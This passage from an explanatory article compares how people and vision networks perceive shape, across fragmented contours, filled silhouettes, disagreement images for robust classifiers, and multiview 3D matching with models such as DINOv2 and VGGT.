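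Half of the participants judged dots and the other half segments, and everyone also judged complete outlines and colour photographs. They saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by noise, as in the model-vs-human experiments. Lonnqvist and colleagues could test networks that produce ImageNet labels by converting those labels to the 12 categories. They also trained a simple classifier on each network's features with 120 fragmented pictures, which gave the networks training on these categories that the participants didn't have.

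People's accuracy rose steeply with the number of fragments. The fitted curve, with $x$ as the percentage of elements present, is

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.29\ln x - 0.51$$

The slope was 0.09 for the ready-made networks with a trained classifier and 0.04 for those using their own labels. The table gives the values calculated from the three curves, where guessing would give 8%.

| Elements present | People | Networks with a trained classifier | Networks using their own labels |
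|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 21% | 25% | 7% |
| 35% | 52% | 35% | 11% |
| 100% | 83% | 44% | 15% |

The networks with a trained classifier did about as well as people when very few fragments were shown, but improved much less with each additional fragment. People and most networks recognised the complete outlines almost perfectly, so the gaps caused the networks' difficulty.

These averages cover networks with very different training. Across all 1,038 networks, accuracy correlated with the number of different training images at 0.81, which explains about two thirds of the variation. It correlated with the amount of computation per image, which usually grows with network size, at only 0.33, which explains about 11%. Network design mattered less than either. Networks began to approach human accuracy only after training on about 5 billion images. GPT-4o came close to human accuracy without a specially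 trained classifier.

Part of the correlation is unsurprising, because the smallest training sets had only a few hundred images, and a network trained on so few recognises very little. The largest sets came from the web, so they are also more varied, and some include text. The results support the view that training data matters more than model size, but they don't separate the effect of the number of images from the effects of variety and text.

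Comparing dots with segments is more informative about which information people and networks use, because both mark the same places on the outline but only the segments show its direction. People recognised the segment versions more often, by 1.96 times the typical spread in scores. The difference was 1.55 times the spread for networks with a trained classifier and 0.84 times for the others. Lonnqvist and colleagues call this preference for aligned fragments an integration bias. It grew with the size of the training set, and networks with a stronger bias were more accurate and robust.

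They also trained networks directly on contour integration. These networks acquired an integration bias and had a higher shape bias on cue-conflict images than networks trained for shape. Because the researchers changed the training, this result is stronger evidence than a correlation that learning contour integration increases shape bias.

The integration bias shows that people and large-data networks both use the direction of the fragments. It is weaker evidence that networks join the fragments as people do. A segment contains more information than a dot, and a network whose early filters respond to direction could use that information without connecting the segments. The experiment also measured only accuracy, so GPT-4o may have missed different objects than people did.

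However, networks can probably learn to connect fragments. *AI Vision Models Can Mimic a Key Step* (John, 2025) describes experiments at Harvard's Kempner Institute in which networks without feedback connections linked fragments into outlines. They did best after training on gently curved contours, which people also detect most easily. In an earlier attempt, a ResNet-50 trained to tell open contours from closed ones did well on familiar kinds of image but generalised very badly.

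Most of the networks tested failed to match people on the contour tests, but this is one failure that shrank as training sets grew.

### Silhouettes filled with crosses

In a 2026 experiment published in *iScience*, Mugihiko Kato, Biyu He and colleagues at New York University separated an object's overall shape from the detail inside it. They compared people with more than 200 networks with varied designs and training methods. According to dpa-AFX's *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen*, the test had 240 images from 48 everyday categories. Some were solid black silhouettes, which keep only the outline. Others kept the inner detail but removed the usual outline, by showing a pattern such as fur or by filling the picture with many small objects packed side by side.

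None of the networks reproduced the human pattern of results across all these conditions. They did consistently worse than people when only the overall shape could identify the object. A follow-up experiment used outlines of animals and objects filled with many small crosses. People still named the objects easily, but most networks failed. Deutschlandfunk (2026) reported that networks labelled cats and butterflies as crossword puzzles, window grids or chain mail.

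The plain silhouettes are better evidence than the crosses that networks have trouble with shape. A field of small crosses looks somewhat like chain mail, so the network may have had information about the cat's outline and still given the name that fitted the crosses. Cue-conflict images have the same weakness. A black silhouette has no texture that could suggest another answer, and networks still did worse than people.

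Vision-language models were more human-like overall than networks trained on images alone, but they lost this advantage when the researchers disrupted an object's overall shape or made it the only clue, as in silhouettes. Xu and colleagues had found a similar advantage on noisy and blurred photographs. The silhouette results suggest that the advantage depends on having some of the object's detail, and that learning from captions doesn't by itself teach a network to recognise an object by its whole outline.

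The networks differed in design, data and training method all at once, so the experiment doesn't show which of these should change. It is evidence that the networks tested don't use silhouettes the way people do, and that existing large web datasets, with or without text, aren't enough to produce human-like use of silhouettes. It doesn't rule out further improvement with scale.

A shape also depends on how its parts fit together. Baker and Elder (2022), in *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, disrupted the arrangement of parts in animal silhouettes while keeping the local features of the outline. This made people less accurate but had little effect on CNNs. The networks had evidently recognised the intact animals without relying much on the arrangement of parts, which could not be seen from their accuracy alone. Making their design or training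 more brain-like did not make them as sensitive to this arrangement as people are.

Newer networks do better on a related test. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* used pairs of images in which the same pieces are arranged to form two different objects, so a network can't distinguish them by the pieces alone. The highest scores went to transformers trained on large datasets, including DINOv2, which was trained without text, and SigLIP 2, which was trained on images paired with text. So some large networks use the arrangement of parts, at least when the parts contain texture and detail as well as outline.

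These results don't show whether CNNs could do the same. Kayyam (2026) argues in *CNNs Don't See Shape* that their texture bias comes from their design and that more data won't remove it. This is hard to defend for shape bias on cue-conflict images, because Lu and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 a strong shape bias by imitating the development of human vision during training. But even the best of those networks missed most of the shapes hidden in the layout of a natural scene, so Kayyam's argument is stronger when applied to the ability to use a whole shape.

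### Images that divide robust networks

Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small misleading changes to an image, so it might be a direct way to make the network use human-like information. Earlier studies found that images designed to influence such networks also influenced people and the brains of monkeys. This could mean that people and these networks have the same boundaries between categories, or only that they use some of the same visual features.

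To find out, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, created images on which two robust networks confidently disagree. They used two CNNs (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). For each pair of networks, they chose two categories, $A$ and $B$, and searched for a picture $x$ with a low value of

$$L(x) = -\log f(A\mid x) - \log g(B\mid x)$$

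Here $f(A\mid x)$ is the probability that one network gives to category $A$, and $g(B\mid x)$ is the probability that the other gives to $B$. If one network gives "lion" a probability of 90% and the other gives "race car" 80% for the same picture, $L$ is about 0.33. If both probabilities are 10%, $L$ is about 4.6.

The search changed the input to an image generator trained on ImageNet, so the results had more of the structure of natural photographs than pictures made by changing pixels one by one, which people often can't recognise. The researchers kept 1,008 images covering eight categories, such as lion, container ship and tailed frog. Ten people judged each image, choosing between the same two categories, and 60 people took part overall.

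The other participants' majority answer predicted an individual's choice about 86% of the time, so most of the images were fairly clear to people. On images designed to make it disagree with another network, each network predicted people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, about the same as the 50% expected from guessing.

The average across the four networks had to be about 50%, however human-like they are. The two networks in a pair always give opposite answers, so every participant agrees with exactly one of them. If people side with ResNet-101 on 70% of the images for a pair, they side with the other network on 30%. But each network was also close to 50% individually, which the design did not require, so none of the four was clearly more human-like than the others. The search could also make each of them confidently wrong about pictures that people mostly agree on.

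The comparison with people is also uneven, because the search targeted weaknesses in the networks but not in people. Reznik and colleagues ran a fairer test with 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the images. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Guessing would produce 50% agreement, so the networks' agreement above chance was a little over half the human level. The networks had clearly learned some of the information people use, but not enough to separate the categories where people do.

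This fits the 2021 benchmark, where the strongest adversarial training made a ResNet-50's errors more consistent with people's, but still far less consistent than people's errors are with each other. Adversarial training can make a network somewhat more human-like without making it use the same information as people. All the networks in the new experiment were adversarially trained, so the results can't show whether networks without that training would have done better or worse.

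The experiment also does not test the effect of scale. The four networks range from 45 to 198 million parameters, but they differ in design and training details, and all four were adversarially trained on ImageNet. When Reznik and colleagues also accounted for confidence, only the two CNNs showed a weak positive relationship with people's judgements. These were the smallest and largest of the four networks, so the result gives no sign of a benefit from size.

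### The same object from another side

Besides its outline, an object's inner contours, shading and shadows also reveal its shape, especially from an unusual viewpoint. For this reason, *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026) used 120,000 images of 3D models of objects, seen from many directions and with their textures swapped. Tests that only require naming an object make it hard to isolate this kind of shape perception, because a handle or a patch of colour may be enough to recognise a mug.

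Bonnen, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Multiview Object Consistency in Humans and Image Models*, used a task that doesn't require naming objects. The observer sees three pictures, two of the same object from different viewpoints and one of another object, and has to pick out the other object. In a variant, the observer picks the picture that matches a sample. The objects include chairs, cars and lamps, but also abstract shapes generated by software, which nobody could recognise from memory. The benchmark has more than 2,000 sets of pictures and 35,000 answers from over 500 people.

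Because guessing succeeds more often with two choices than with three, Bonnen and colleagues put all accuracies on a common scale:

$$a_{norm} = \frac{a-g}{1-g}$$

Here $a$ is the share of correct answers and $g$ is the share expected from guessing. With three choices, 85% accuracy gives a score of (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or about 0.78. A score of 0 means accuracy is no better than guessing, and 1 means every answer is correct.

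On this scale, people averaged 78%. The best network, DINOv2-Giant, reached 44%, even though the researchers had trained a simple classifier on its features to tell same from different. CLIP networks averaged 29%. Masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of images, did no better than guessing, whatever their size.

Making DINOv2 13 times larger raised its accuracy from 32% to 44%. If every further 13-fold increase also added 12 points, matching human accuracy would take a network more than a thousand times larger than DINOv2-Giant. This is only a rough extrapolation from two networks, but it shows how little size alone had achieved. CLIP networks also improved with size, but the masked autoencoders didn't, so the benefit of size depended on the training method.

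People had much more time on this task than in the 200-millisecond experiments. In earlier work that Bonnen and colleagues cite, people who saw the pictures for less than 100 milliseconds did about as well as networks, and they pulled ahead only with more time. More time lets people move their eyes between the pictures and compare them part by part. A single-image network processes each picture separately, and the two resulting lists of numbers are compared only afterwards. It may therefore resemble a person's first glance better than you would expect from the overall scores.

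### Learning from several views of one scene

Two years later, in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026) found that VGGT reached human accuracy. VGGT is a transformer with about a billion parameters, about the same size as DINOv2-Giant. It was trained on sets of images that show the same scene from different positions, to predict where each camera stood and how far away every point in each image was.

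VGGT also estimates how confident it is about each distance. If $e$ is the error in the predicted distance at one pixel and $c$ is the confidence, the main part of the training error for that pixel is

$$L = c\,|e| - \alpha\log c$$

where $\alpha$ is a fixed constant. High confidence makes a mistake more costly, but the second term discourages low confidence everywhere. For a given error, $L$ is lowest when $c = \alpha/|e|$, so halving the error doubles the best confidence. VGGT therefore learns to be confident where it can work out the distance accurately and unsure where it can't.

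The researchers used this confidence to find the odd picture out without training VGGT on the task. They gave it the three possible pairs of pictures, one pair at a time. Confidence should be high when two pictures show the same object, because many points in one correspond to points in the other, and low when they show different objects. The researchers took the picture whose pairs produced the lowest confidence as VGGT's choice.

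| Observer | How it chose | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People, 2024 study | looked at the pictures | 78% |
| DINOv2-Giant | classifier trained on similar trials | 44% |
| People, 2026 study | looked at the pictures | 79% |
| VGGT | its own confidence | 83% |
| DINOv2-Large | distances between its vectors | 29% |

The difference between VGGT and people was not statistically significant. VGGT first processes each picture with an unchanged DINOv2-Large, so DINOv2-Large's features were good enough for human-level accuracy once later layers had learned to relate several views. The 29% score somewhat understates what DINOv2 can do, because the 2026 study used it without a trained classifier, but even DINOv2-Giant with a trained classifier was far behind.

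Trials that were difficult for VGGT also tended to be difficult for people. Bonnen and colleagues divided the trials into 30 groups by how clearly VGGT's confidence favoured its choice. Human accuracy averaged 63.0% in the least clear group and 92.5% in the clearest, and the correlation across the groups was 0.83. Because this correlation is based on group averages, VGGT's confidence would predict human success on a single trial less well.

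For reaction times, the researchers used another measure, the earliest of VGGT's 24 layers at which its features identified the right picture and continued to do so in every later layer. This "solution time" predicted how long people took. VGGT always runs all its layers, so it doesn't spend longer on hard trials, but the information it needs for them appears in later layers.

This is the clearest case in which a change in training rather than size removed a large gap between people and networks. But several things changed together: VGGT learned from related views instead of separate pictures, its training included correct distances and camera positions, and it processes the pictures of a pair jointly. Bonnen and colleagues compare its training signals with what people learn from having two eyes and moving around, but children don't receive an exact distance for every point they see. To find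 out which change removed the gap, researchers would have to train the same network on the same scenes without the distances, or without letting it combine views.

Bowers and colleagues' objection applies to this success too. Larger viewpoint changes and more similar objects make trials harder for almost any observer, so people and VGGT could find the same trials difficult while solving them differently. Researchers can run a stronger test with this task by varying viewpoint and similarity separately. If VGGT and people use the same information, each change should affect both in the same way.
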